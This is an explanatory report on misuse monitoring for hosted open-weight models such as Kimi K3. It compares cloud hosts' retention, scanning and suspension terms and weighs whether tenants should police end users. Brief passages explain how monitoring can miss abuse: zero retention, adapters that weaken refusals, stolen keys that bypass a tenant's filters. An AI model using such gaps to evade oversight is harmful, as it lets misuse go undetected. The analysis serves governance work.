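# Who monitors misuse when many small organizations share one hosted open model

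## How one hosted open model serves many organizations

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The largest ones need far more hardware than a small organization owns, so small organizations mostly rent access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines. The host usually did not train the model, and it does not know the end users, because its customers build their own services on the model and deal with those users themselves. When somebody uses one of these services to write malware or run a fraud, the request passes through several companies, and it is not obvious which of them should notice the misuse, fix the model or intervene.

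The developer is the organization that trained the model and released its weights. A tenant is an organization that buys access and builds a service on the model, and an end user is a person or program that uses the tenant's service. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models, tells tenants in its privacy documentation that "End Users are your users, not DigitalOcean's." Often a reseller, such as a cloud marketplace, passes the tenant's requests to the host.

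Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is served through a chain of this kind. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July. By 30 July, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud could use it through Fireworks AI, a company that runs open-weight models for others, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Foundry, Microsoft's platform for choosing and managing AI models, handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the computation. The tenant in the example is a small software firm that sells a coding assistant to other businesses. To attract such customers, Microsoft offers start-ups up to $150,000 in credits and a blueprint for connecting an application to a Fireworks model, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models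 Available to Startups on Azure Foundry*.

### The path of one request

When an end user types a question into the firm's assistant, the firm's server identifies the customer and adds its own instructions and any files the question needs. It then sends everything to an address in the firm's Foundry project with an API key, a secret string that ties the request to a paying account. The sample code in Fireworks AI's *Microsoft Foundry* guide contains the address, the key, a model name and the messages, but nothing that identifies a person. A firm that follows the sample will send every end user's requests under one key.

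Foundry checks the key, counts the traffic against the firm's quota and applies a guardrail, a set of filters on the model's use. The guardrail is Microsoft's default unless the customer selects another configuration. The request then goes to Fireworks, whose machines hold K3's weights in memory. K3 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It has 896 blocks of parameters, or "experts", and sends each token through 16 of them, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The answer returns through Foundry to the firm's server, and the firm shows it to the user, with Moonshot taking no part in any of these steps.

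Under its *Zero Data Retention* policy, Fireworks AI does not store prompts and outputs after serving them. The text exists only in volatile memory while the machines process the request, or for several minutes with prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice. Fireworks does log metadata such as the number of tokens. A large exception is its Responses interface, which manages whole conversations for the tenant and stores prompts, answers and tool calls for 30 days unless the tenant switches storage off. For K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Microsoft (2026) lets tenants choose whether Foundry or Fireworks manages those conversations, so the choice of interface also affects which company holds the text.

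Other providers attach their own conditions. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers who want zero retention must not enable a session feature that caches data for up to 24 hours. LiveKit, which sells tools for voice agents, tells customers that the term "zero data retention" "is not a certification or a standard test". A host with zero retention can still filter live traffic, but it can't review earlier prompts after a complaint.

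Fireworks runs the machines. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, gives the location as "Fireworks infrastructure" and warns customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems. The contractual arrangement is less clear. The customer pays Microsoft, and Fireworks AI tells Foundry customers that they need no separate contract with it. In *Frontier open and custom models, inside Azure*, Fireworks AI calls itself a "first-party Microsoft subprocessor", meaning a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf, and says it operates under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft, however, labels the same service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and names Fireworks as the publisher. Under a clause in Law Insider's *Microsoft Products Clause Samples*, Microsoft is not a party to the terms between a customer and the publisher of such a product, and the customer alone is liable for using it.

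These two descriptions conflict. Microsoft's deserves more weight because Microsoft presents it as part of the terms for using the model, whereas Fireworks makes its statement on a sales page. But a small firm that sees one Azure bill could easily believe it has bought a Microsoft service that Microsoft takes responsibility for.

In its K3 licence, Moonshot AI also requires any company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with it once the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Companies that only relay requests to somebody else's copy are exempt, which seems to cover resellers. Moonshot may therefore have a direct contract with a large host, but it doesn't need one with the small firm.

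The chain can also change while the model stays the same. In November 2026 Microsoft began to offer K3.1 Pro directly in Foundry at $2.30 per million input tokens, and days later it added the Fireworks version at $2.05 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft treats the models it supplies directly differently from those it passes on. It runs its own safety assessments on the models it supplies, according to the company blog post *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026). For models designated "Azure Direct", Microsoft also processes customers' data to look for uses that break its terms. If the Foundry version of K3.1 Pro is in that class, a firm that chooses the cheaper Fireworks version is also choosing a different company to monitor its traffic.

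### Why small organizations rent

K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Zhang (2026) estimated the cost of running them in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*. The title gives two million yuan as the minimum cost of entry. Loading the model takes at least eight top-end accelerator chips, in a server that costs $250,000 to $350,000, but that server would be too slow for a commercial service. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, the equivalent of eight such servers, and electricity could add nearly a million yuan a year. Zhang concluded that the first real users of the open weights were hosting companies and cloud platforms, which could spread the cost over many customers.

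Firms that rent a hosted model pay a small monthly bill instead. Fireworks charges $2.05 per million input tokens and $10.35 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so a firm that sends 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million would pay about $412.

Moonshot needs the hosts too. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies meet that demand with their own machines. Krywko also noted that open weights are not the same as open source, because a developer can publish the parameters and still keep the training data and the model's history private. A host can therefore run K3 without knowing how Moonshot trained it.

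The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5, the strongest Anthropic model in the comparison. The gap was wider in hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on recent software flaws, up from 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. In a multi-step scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven in ten. These figures date from summer 2026, and both groups have newer models now.

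Those hacking tests used versions of the closed models with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers do not get. Moonshot AI's in-house coding benchmark includes some security tasks, and the company reports that, with safeguards on, Claude Fable 5 refused or fell back on 14 of the 80 tasks, while 10 triggered the cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI can operate such safeguards because they serve their own models. With K3 on Fireworks, any safeguard outside the model has to come from the host, the reseller or the tenant.

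### One copy of the weights, many customers

Serving many customers from the same running system is called multi-tenancy. Fireworks AI sells Kimi K3 this way on its pay-per-token service. Customers have separate accounts and keys, but their requests go to shared machines with the same weights. On 3 November 2026, Fireworks AI's notice *Service Degradation for Kimi K3 US* (2026) recorded a fault in a single component, "Kimi K3 US", which the company fixed within nine minutes. A fault in a shared component can slow service for every customer who depends on it, and a filter that the host installs there can cover all of them.

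Tenants can share the same weights and still have different models by using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that each customize the base model for one tenant. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For an input x and one of the model's weight matrices W, the base model computes Wx, and the adapted model computes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices that the tenant has trained. If W is square and 7,168 numbers wide, the width of K3's attention layers, it holds about 51 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adds about 229,000, or less than half of one per cent.

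The host keeps W in memory once and applies the right A and B to each request, so an additional customized model is almost free to serve. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* makes this point in announcing a private preview of adapters for K3. One deployment can carry up to 100 adapters, according to Fireworks AI's *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?*. A tenant's extra training can weaken the refusals that the developer built in. The firm in the example would have to go to Fireworks directly to use an adapter, because Foundry, its present route, accepts only complete sets of custom weights.

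How much a host can observe depends on what it rents out. An endpoint is the address to which customers send requests. On a shared endpoint, the host runs the software, knows which model it is serving and can compare one customer's traffic with that of thousands of others. On a dedicated endpoint, the host reserves machines for a single customer. It can still inspect prompts, because they pass through its software, but if the customer has loaded its own weights, the host may not know how the model will behave.

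Suppliers that rent out bare machines see the least of how customers use a model. In *Kimi K3*, Vast.ai, a marketplace for computing power, offers a dedicated server with eight B300 chips on which customers can run the model. The customer controls the software, so the hardware's owner knows who pays and how hard the chips are working but cannot ordinarily see the prompts. The owner is also no longer a host in the full sense, because the customer runs the model.

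### Three jobs, and who has the means to do them

Abuse monitoring means checking requests, outputs and account behaviour for forbidden use. Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and somebody has to preserve its effects when others customize the model. Incident response means stopping misuse once somebody has found it, working out what happened, telling the people affected and preventing a repeat. Several companies can help with each job. The dispute is over which should be the accountable party, the one organization that must answer for the job even if others do part of it.

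Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, first released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) as a framework for developers. After public comment, the coalition expanded it to cover hosting services, companies that adapt models and application developers. The expanded version assigns each safeguard for open models to a primary actor and sometimes a secondary one. A company like Fireworks is both a hosting service and an application developer under this guidance, and neither description specifies who should check the prompts. The coalition's "hosting services" include websites where people upload and share models, and the moderation it asks of them is mostly a review of the models and their documentation. It places companies that offer "hosted models accessible via API" among the application developers.

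The table sets out what each company in the K3 example can see and change on the shared endpoint.

| | Developer (Moonshot) | Host (Fireworks) | Reseller (Microsoft Foundry) | Tenant (the small firm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees prompts and outputs | No | Yes, in passing; stores them only with certain features | Yes, in passing; may store conversations it manages | Yes, for as long as it keeps logs |
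| Sees account data | Its own dealings with the host | Usage, plus whatever Microsoft shares | The tenant's identity, billing and usage | Its end users' accounts |
| Sees end-user identity | No | No, unless the tenant sends it | No, unless the tenant sends it | Yes, if it makes users register |
| Knows the purpose | No | Only by inference from the traffic | What the tenant declares, plus inference | Its product's purpose, and often the user's |
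| Can change weights | In new releases; cannot recall old copies | Yes, in the copy it serves | No, but can withdraw the model from sale | Not in the shared copy |
| Can change filters | Can publish them for others to install | Yes, for all traffic | Yes, through the guardrail | Yes, in its own service and by choosing a guardrail |
| Can act on accounts | No | Can block traffic from a deployment | Can suspend the tenant or cancel its key | Can ban one end user or replace the key |

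The tenant knows the most about each person but sees only what happens on its own service. Fireworks sees traffic from many tenants, but if one person misused three tenants' services, Fireworks would see three unconnected streams of text.

### Three threats

A malicious tenant opens an account to misuse the model. It may have no end users, or it may sell a service to people who want to commit fraud. Requiring it to police itself is useless, because it writes the instructions, chooses among the available guardrails and keeps the only full logs. The companies upstream therefore have to detect the misuse, and they can close the account without harming innocent users.

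When an honest tenant has a malicious end user, most of the tenant's traffic is still legitimate. Suppose one customer of the coding assistant asks for help breaking into a company's network. The firm that runs the assistant can look up that customer, read the earlier conversation and close that customer's login. Fireworks would see a few bad requests among thousands of ordinary ones, and cutting off the deployment would also cut off all the firm's other customers.

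A thief who finds a firm's access key in leaked code can send requests straight to the Foundry address, bypassing the firm's login page, filters and logs. The Foundry guardrail still applies because it is part of the deployment. The firm may learn of the theft only from its usage figures or its bill, while Microsoft and Fireworks can notice a sudden change in volume or content. Even so, an older Microsoft cloud agreement made the customer responsible for keeping its credentials secret and promptly reporting any possible misuse.

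A malicious tenant, a malicious end user, and a thief with a stolen key can all look the same to Fireworks, because each request for attack code arrives under the tenant's account with no name attached. Yet Fireworks should respond differently to each. It should close the account if the tenant is malicious, alert the tenant if an end user is malicious, and cancel the key if it was stolen.

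## What hosting companies' policies say now

Hosts and resellers state in their terms which of these steps they may take and which they leave to the tenant. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, DigitalOcean, Together AI and Fireworks all sell access to open-weight models. As of late 2026, several of them make the tenant responsible for its end users and keep broad rights to close accounts, and most store few prompts by default. They monitor some closed models much more heavily than open-weight ones, often because the closed models' developers require it.

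### Responsibility for end users

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and for what the models generate. AWS's Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025, covers both Amazon's and other developers' models. Customers may not "facilitate or allow others to use" the services for deception, unlawful tracking or sexual images of people who have not consented. A tenant that knows one of its users is running a disinformation campaign and does nothing would break this rule. The word "allow" might also cover a tenant that never checked what its users were doing, but the clause doesn't specify.

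Microsoft gives tenants a further duty when they use Fireworks models on Foundry. In guidance from May 2026, when the service was in preview, Microsoft made customers "solely responsible" for judging whether a model suits their purpose, including any safety tests before they offer it to their own customers. Microsoft does not evaluate these models itself, and it treats Anthropic's models the same way. The small firm with the coding assistant would therefore have to assess K3 itself or rely on Moonshot's published results. Foundry includes testing tools, but a firm with a few engineers is unlikely to test a model of K3's size as thoroughly as Microsoft could.

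Some model developers add further duties. Microsoft says that tenants building on Black Forest Labs models through Foundry must bind their end users by contract to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

Fireworks's own terms are harder to apply to a tenant with customers. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Fireworks's terms make a business responsible for all use by its employees and contractors, but its summary does not mention the business's customers. The summary also says the licence is for "personal or internal business purposes", which does not clearly cover a firm that sells a service built on the model.

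### Retention and review on Amazon Bedrock

AWS keeps prompts for abuse detection only when customers use certain models. If a customer calls Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, AWS stores every prompt and output for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on the stored text. AWS staff may read anything that a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags. By 23 November 2026, AWS had extended this policy to Fable 5.2, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

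For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days. It exempts four open-weight OpenAI models by name: gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two GPT OSS Safeguard models. The exemption was still in force in November 2026.

Other open-weight models get the same treatment as gpt-oss. AWS lists only OpenAI and Anthropic models as requiring retention. For all other models, it "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find breaches of its own terms or the developer's. AWS can therefore scan prompts to an open-weight model but doesn't commit to doing so. It was more specific in 2024, when it described classifiers that assigned a type of harm and a level of confidence to inputs and outputs. It told customers then that it might run these classifiers on other developers' models, but that no human would see the content.

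AWS makes a firmer commitment about images. Its terms state that it "uses" automated detection to check them for apparent child sexual abuse material, rather than that it may do so. If it finds such an image, it may block the request, store and review the image to confirm what it contains, and report it to the authorities.

Tenants control storage through a setting with several levels. At "none", AWS writes nothing to permanent storage, while at "aws_review" it may store content and let its staff read it. Each model has a minimum level, and Fable 5's is above "none", so a tenant that has chosen "none" gets an error when it calls Fable 5. If the tenant raises the level for Fable 5, AWS still stores nothing from models that permit "none". An administrator can also lock a whole organization at "none", in which case AWS will have no prompts to examine after an incident.

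AWS staff review prompts only when a model's developer has made review a condition of access, and not every closed model has that condition. Claude Opus 4.8 is closed but permits "none" for data retention, so AWS keeps none of its traffic. In June 2026, AWS told customers that Anthropic required 30-day storage and human review for Fable 5. Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June and also covers customers who reach its models through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

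Anthropic can impose this condition because no cloud company can offer Fable without its permission. Moonshot has less power over a host that has already downloaded K3, though it could try to add a similar condition to the separate agreement its licence requires large hosts to make.

Contracts also differ by model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS sells Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and adds only each model's public licence to its own terms. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own contract with the tenant, and may ask the tenant to verify its identity and explain its use. It may also suspend access if the tenant or any of its users breaks the usage policy. Both AWS and Anthropic can therefore enforce rules against a Claude tenant, while a Qwen tenant deals with AWS.

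AWS has changed these terms often, and ConductAtlas recorded two sets of changes in June 2026. On 1 June, AWS gave itself the right to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations. On 9 June, it limited that storage to identified models and began to require consent from users of certain Anthropic models before sending their content to Anthropic. By late November, AWS was no longer sharing content with any developer.

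### Google and DigitalOcean

Google Cloud makes a similar distinction on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI. As of 29 November 2026, Google may log prompts to its own models to look for abuse. For OpenAI's flagship models, it logs prompts, uploaded files and answers for up to 30 days by default, and customers need OpenAI's approval for an exemption. Google describes no abuse logging for open-weight models in the same guide. But it reserves the right to log more for models it classes as "Advanced AI", so it could presumably apply stricter rules to a powerful open-weight model.

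DigitalOcean ordinarily stores no prompts or outputs for the models on its own machines, according to documentation it last checked on 10 November 2026. Tenants who want to use Claude Fable through DigitalOcean must accept 30 days of storage for trust and safety reviews.

For batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once, DigitalOcean also keeps policy-violating content for up to a year to comply with law enforcement. It does not explain how that content is identified. The rule may not cover open-weight models, because DigitalOcean describes its batch service as a pass-through to OpenAI and Anthropic.

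DigitalOcean offers an optional feature called Signals that helps tenants find problems in their own services. It stores records of end users' conversations, groups them into sessions and labels them so that tenants can search them. DigitalOcean promises not to combine one tenant's records with another's. This protects tenants' confidentiality but also prevents DigitalOcean from using Signals to spot an abuser who moves from one tenant to another.

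### Microsoft's two sets of rules

In April 2026, Microsoft described a fairly complete monitoring system for its "Azure Direct" models, which include OpenAI's. Classifiers check prompts and outputs for harmful content and rate its severity. Other software then examines the customer's behaviour over time and gives a higher score to frequent or severe violations and to repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

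If the score suggests abuse, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample without storing the text. When the automated review's confidence is too low, authorized employees may read the sample.

Microsoft offers to switch off human review only for customers with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme, so a small firm that signs up online probably cannot get this. Microsoft also warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

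This system may not cover the firm in the K3 example. Microsoft describes it only for Azure Direct models and leaves privacy and security for non-Microsoft products to separate terms. K3 still gets the Foundry guardrail, but neither Microsoft nor Fireworks AI specifies in its guide to the service which of them would look for a pattern across many requests. If a thief used the firm's key to send hundreds of borderline prompts, the guardrail might block some, but neither company commits in its guide to detecting the series.

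Microsoft also hosts some models on behalf of their publishers in its older Foundry portal. It screens prompts and outputs there if content filtering is on, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. It may give the publisher a customer's contact details and usage volume, but it does not share prompts or outputs, so the publisher could learn who its customers are without learning how they use the model.

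### Zero retention at Together and Fireworks

Together AI, another company that runs open-weight models for others, now turns on zero data retention by default for new organizations. According to its *Privacy and security*, as it stood on 23 September 2026, the company stored prompts and answers by default and might use them to improve its products. By 25 November it had reversed the default. Together describes the new default only for new organizations, so an older organization that never changed the setting may still have storage on.

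When prompt storage is off, Together AI still keeps token counts, model names, timestamps, account details and any files the customer uploads for fine-tuning. Its December 2025 privacy policy allows it to share personal data to investigate possible wrongdoing, but if it has stored no prompts, it will have little to share beyond account and usage records.

Customers must turn on prompt storage to use "passthrough" models, for which Together AI forwards requests to another provider. For the models that Together runs itself, the developer receives no traffic. Together promises to serve these models as their developers published them, and says it does not "force system prompts, or layer censorship on top". This suggests that Together adds no general content filter, though a company could check traffic for abuse without calling that censorship. If it adds none, the developer's safety training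 is the only barrier to harmful output unless the customer adds another.

Fireworks AI's zero-retention default was still in force on 2 December 2026, with exceptions for batch jobs and managed conversations. ConductAtlas's *Zero Data Retention for Open Model Prompts* records the same promise in the company's privacy policy of 5 May 2026. Stored conversations may disappear within about an hour, long before the 30-day limit, so a tenant cannot count on them as evidence. Enterprise administrators can also have Fireworks reject any request that would leave a record of its content.

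Google and AWS also store conversations by default in some of their interfaces, mainly so that tenants can resume them. The records could also help someone investigate a complaint.

Zero retention also makes it harder for a host to connect one prompt with later ones. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions, whereas its existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each one separately.

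### What happens to an account in breach

If AWS's systems identify a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask how the customer uses Bedrock. It may then suspend access to one model or to the whole service if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. A small firm could lose access because the account still lists a former administrator's email address that nobody checks.

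For Azure Direct models, Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem and prevent it from happening again. Microsoft may suspend or terminate access if the customer does nothing, or the abuse is severe or recurs.

Fireworks's terms give it more freedom. They allow it to suspend or terminate an account "with or without cause", and with or without notice, according to the text that ConductAtlas preserves. ConductAtlas also reports that Fireworks decides at its sole discretion whether content is "harmful or objectionable". These clauses would let Fireworks act within minutes against a malicious tenant, but they would also let it cut off an honest firm without warning because of one bad customer.

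All these measures apply to the tenant's access, not to an individual end user's, so an honest tenant needs to receive the warning and find the person responsible before the host suspends the account.

### The terms side by side

In the table, "not stated" means the company's documentation on data handling or abuse does not settle the point, though its full contract may.

| Service and date | Who answers for end users | Scanning of prompts | Storage of prompts and outputs | Human review | Account in breach |
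|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock, open-weight models (November 2026) | Tenant | "May" scan text; checks images for child sexual abuse material | None for abuse detection, except suspected abuse images | None, except possible review of suspected abuse images | Request for information, then possible suspension |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 (November 2026) | Tenant | Yes | All traffic, up to 30 days | Possible, by AWS staff | As above; Anthropic may also suspend |
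| Microsoft Foundry, Azure Direct models (April 2026) | Not stated | Yes, including patterns over time | Samples for human review; period not stated | Possible, if automated review is not enough | Email, usually a chance to fix the problem, then possible suspension or termination |
| Microsoft Foundry, Fireworks models such as K3 (May to December 2026) | Tenant | Guardrail on by default; pattern monitoring not stated | None by default, according to Fireworks; some conversation features store content | Not stated | Not stated |
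| Google Cloud, open-weight models (29 November 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | No abuse logs described; one interface stores conversations by default | Not stated | Not stated |
| DigitalOcean, models on its own machines (10 November 2026) | Tenant | Not stated | None, unless the tenant turns on Signals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Together AI, models on its own machines (29 November 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | None by default for new organizations | Not stated | Not stated |
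| Fireworks AI, bought directly (May to December 2026) | Business answers for employees and contractors; its customers not stated | Not stated | None by default, except batch jobs and managed conversations | Not stated | Suspension or termination, with or without notice or cause |

The gaps are largest in the columns on scanning and human review. Companies describe storage in detail, probably because business customers ask about confidentiality before they buy. They have less commercial reason to explain how they look for abuse, and a detailed explanation could help people evade the checks.

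### Enforcement in practice

A company's terms show what it has promised and which powers it has kept, but not how often it uses those powers. AWS's terms would allow it to scan every prompt to an open-weight Qwen model, or none. AWS used the same cautious wording in a post on Bedrock security, writing that the service "might implement" automated detection. It also suggested that customers add their own safety checks.

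The promises about storage are firmer than the terms on suspension. Fireworks would break its own privacy policy if it kept a tenant's prompts without permission. Its suspension clause allows it to suspend a tenant that is running a fraud but does not require it to.

None of the six companies includes a count of flagged prompts, warnings or suspended accounts in its documentation for these rules. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index showed a similar lack of detail in the acceptable use policies of ten leading developers. All ten published the uses they forbade, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Those findings are three years old and concern developers, so they are weak evidence about how AWS or Fireworks behaves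 today.

Even a published number of suspensions would be hard to interpret. Twenty suspensions in a year could mean that a host had very little abuse or that it rarely looked for any. An outsider would also need to know how much traffic the host scanned, how many alerts it investigated and how many of those were false alarms.

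## The case for making tenants responsible

A host can see what people ask an AI model to write, but usually not what they will do with the answer. The tenant built the service, knows what it is for and can often find out who is using it. Some researchers and policy groups have made arguments that suggest the tenant should police it.

### The argument from context

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email can look like any other email. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also rule out harmless uses such as marketing.

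Users can leave anything that would reveal a harmful purpose out of their requests. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, and a propagandist could request accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever its purpose, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

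This problem could come up every day with the coding assistant built on Kimi K3. Suppose a user asks for a script that tries a list of common passwords on a login page. A student on a security course, a tester hired by the page's owner and an attacker could all send the same request. Fireworks would receive only the request, while the firm that runs the assistant might know that the customer is a security company with a contract to test that page. If the firm doesn't know, it can ask. It could also limit such scripts to customers who have proved they own the system they want to test.

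Safety engineers in other fields already assess a system for the setting in which it will be used. For a self-driving car, that means the roads, speed limits and weather in which it will operate (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). Researchers working on the safety of large AI models more often study what a model could do in general.

Context also matters in choosing a filter. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared commercial filters, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, and found that stricter security often made a system less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI and included its filter in the comparison, so their ranking of products deserves some caution, but the trade-off is plausible. A host that uses one filter for everybody has to settle on one level of strictness, while a tenant can choose a strict filter for a children's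 homework helper or a loose one for a security course.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against relying on the model but did not propose that tenants take over. Many of the defences they favour are run by third parties, such as email providers that scan for phishing. Their argument supports tenant responsibility only where the tenant has the missing context. The firm in the example sells to other businesses, so it may know which company sent a request but not which employee typed it or why.

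A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, and recommends choosing case by case.

### Oversight of operators

In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public how to hold companies accountable for AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, replied that regulators should focus on operators, the parties that deploy an algorithm, because they make the most important decisions about its effects on society.

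When an algorithm caused harm, regulators would ask whether its operator had intended the harm or been negligent, and how hard the operator had tried to prevent it. Penalties would be small or absent for harmless mistakes and largest for deliberate harm. The coding firm would have a good defence if it had checked its logs and quickly closed an abuser's account, but a poor one if it had ignored three complaints about the same customer.

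The think tank was mostly writing about other cases, such as companies that screen job applicants with software and a school district that used an algorithm to plan bus routes. In those cases the operator decides how to use the algorithm, whereas a tenant whose customer misuses a coding assistant has less control over the outcome. The word "operator" is also ambiguous in the K3 example because Fireworks operates the model and the firm operates the service, although the think tank's definition seems to fit the firm better.

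NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) cites this comment among the good reasons to hold deployers accountable. The agency agreed that a system's effects depend on how and where it is deployed, and that nobody can identify every risk beforehand. But it also found good reasons to hold developers accountable, because they know things about the model that deployers do not. It concluded that both should be accountable for their parts, with developers explaining the intended uses and deployers reporting what happened in practice.

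### Honest tenants, dishonest tenants and stolen keys

The case for tenant responsibility is strongest when an honest tenant has a malicious end user. A coding firm, for example, can ask a suspected customer for an explanation before disabling their login, and its other customers keep their access.

The firm can also judge the account as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging prompts one at a time, because an account may have sent hundreds of prompts, which an investigator may be able to match to an attack that has already happened. The firm can do this only if it requires people to log in and keeps records. A determined user can still give a false name or pretend to be a security tester, so what the firm knows about its users depends on how well it checks them.

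A malicious tenant, such as a fraud ring that rents K3 to write phishing emails, would be monitoring its own use. Penalties might deter a company with a known address and assets to lose, but the ring can sign up under a false name and leave before anybody investigates.

Many bad tenants are probably careless rather than criminal. A start-up might sell an "uncensored" chatbot and avoid asking what its customers do with it. A legal duty to check could help in such cases, because the start-up has a business to protect and could do the checks. It would still have a conflict of interest whenever the customer it ought to ban was one of its largest.

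A thief with a stolen key bypasses the tenant's service. The tenant can make theft less likely by keeping the key out of published code and replacing it regularly, and a low usage quota would limit the damage. It is reasonable to hold the tenant responsible for those precautions, but less reasonable to expect it to read the thief's prompts.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring "anyone who hosts a model", open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, so they would not leave monitoring to tenants. They cite the least-cost avoider principle, which assigns the duty to prevent a harm to the party that can do so most cheaply. When the harm comes from a malicious end user, that party may well be the tenant, if the tenant is large enough to do the work.

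### The cost for a small firm

Four people working 40 hours a week in separate shifts can cover 160 of the week's 168 hours. If each costs an employer $150,000 a year, this minimal monitoring team costs $600,000 a year. A small firm that spends $412 a month on a hosted model pays roughly $4,900 a year, so the team would cost more than 120 times as much as the model. If 2,000 tenants shared the team, each would pay $300 a year, or about 6 per cent of that firm's model bill.

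These round figures are only an illustration, and they assume that each tenant needs less than five minutes of the shared team's 160 hours a week. If every tenant's alerts took half an hour a week, the team would need 25 people and each tenant would pay $1,875 a year, the same as it would spend if its own engineer did the work at the same salary.

Sharing monitoring saves money on work that every firm would otherwise duplicate, such as staying on call at night, learning to recognize a new type of fraud and setting up the software. It does not make reading alerts cheaper. A firm with 50 customers may need only a few minutes of review a week, but it still needs somebody who knows what to look for and will answer a warning at night.

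Many small organizations appear to have no one responsible for AI governance. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* drew 351 responses between February and May 2025, about a third of them from organizations with 500 or fewer employees. Only 36 per cent of these small organizations had a role or office for AI governance, compared with more than 60 per cent of larger ones. The same share of small organizations had a plan for responding to AI incidents. Asked what held them back, 54 per cent of small organizations named pressure to release products quickly and 40 per cent named a lack of budget.

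Gradient Flow gives two conflicting figures for small organizations that monitor their AI systems in production, 9 per cent and 29 per cent. Both are well below the 48 per cent for all organizations. But only 30 per cent of organizations had put generative AI into production, so few respondents had much to monitor. The question also covered accuracy and drift (a gradual change in a system's performance) as well as misuse, so some of those who answered yes may never check for misuse.

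Firms like the one in the example could be in a worse position than the survey suggests. Gradient Flow recruited respondents partly through newsletters, including that of Pacific AI, the survey's sponsor, and people who answer a survey on AI governance probably care about it more than most. The results also count a company with 400 employees as small, though it could afford staff that a firm of ten could not. More recently, Maor (2026) complained in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organizations were adopting open-weight models without dealing with the risks.

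### Free guard models and shared software

Small tenants could answer the objection about cost by sharing the work, and some of the software is already free. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight guard models, which are separate models that classify prompts or outputs as allowed or forbidden. They have 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone may use and modify them.

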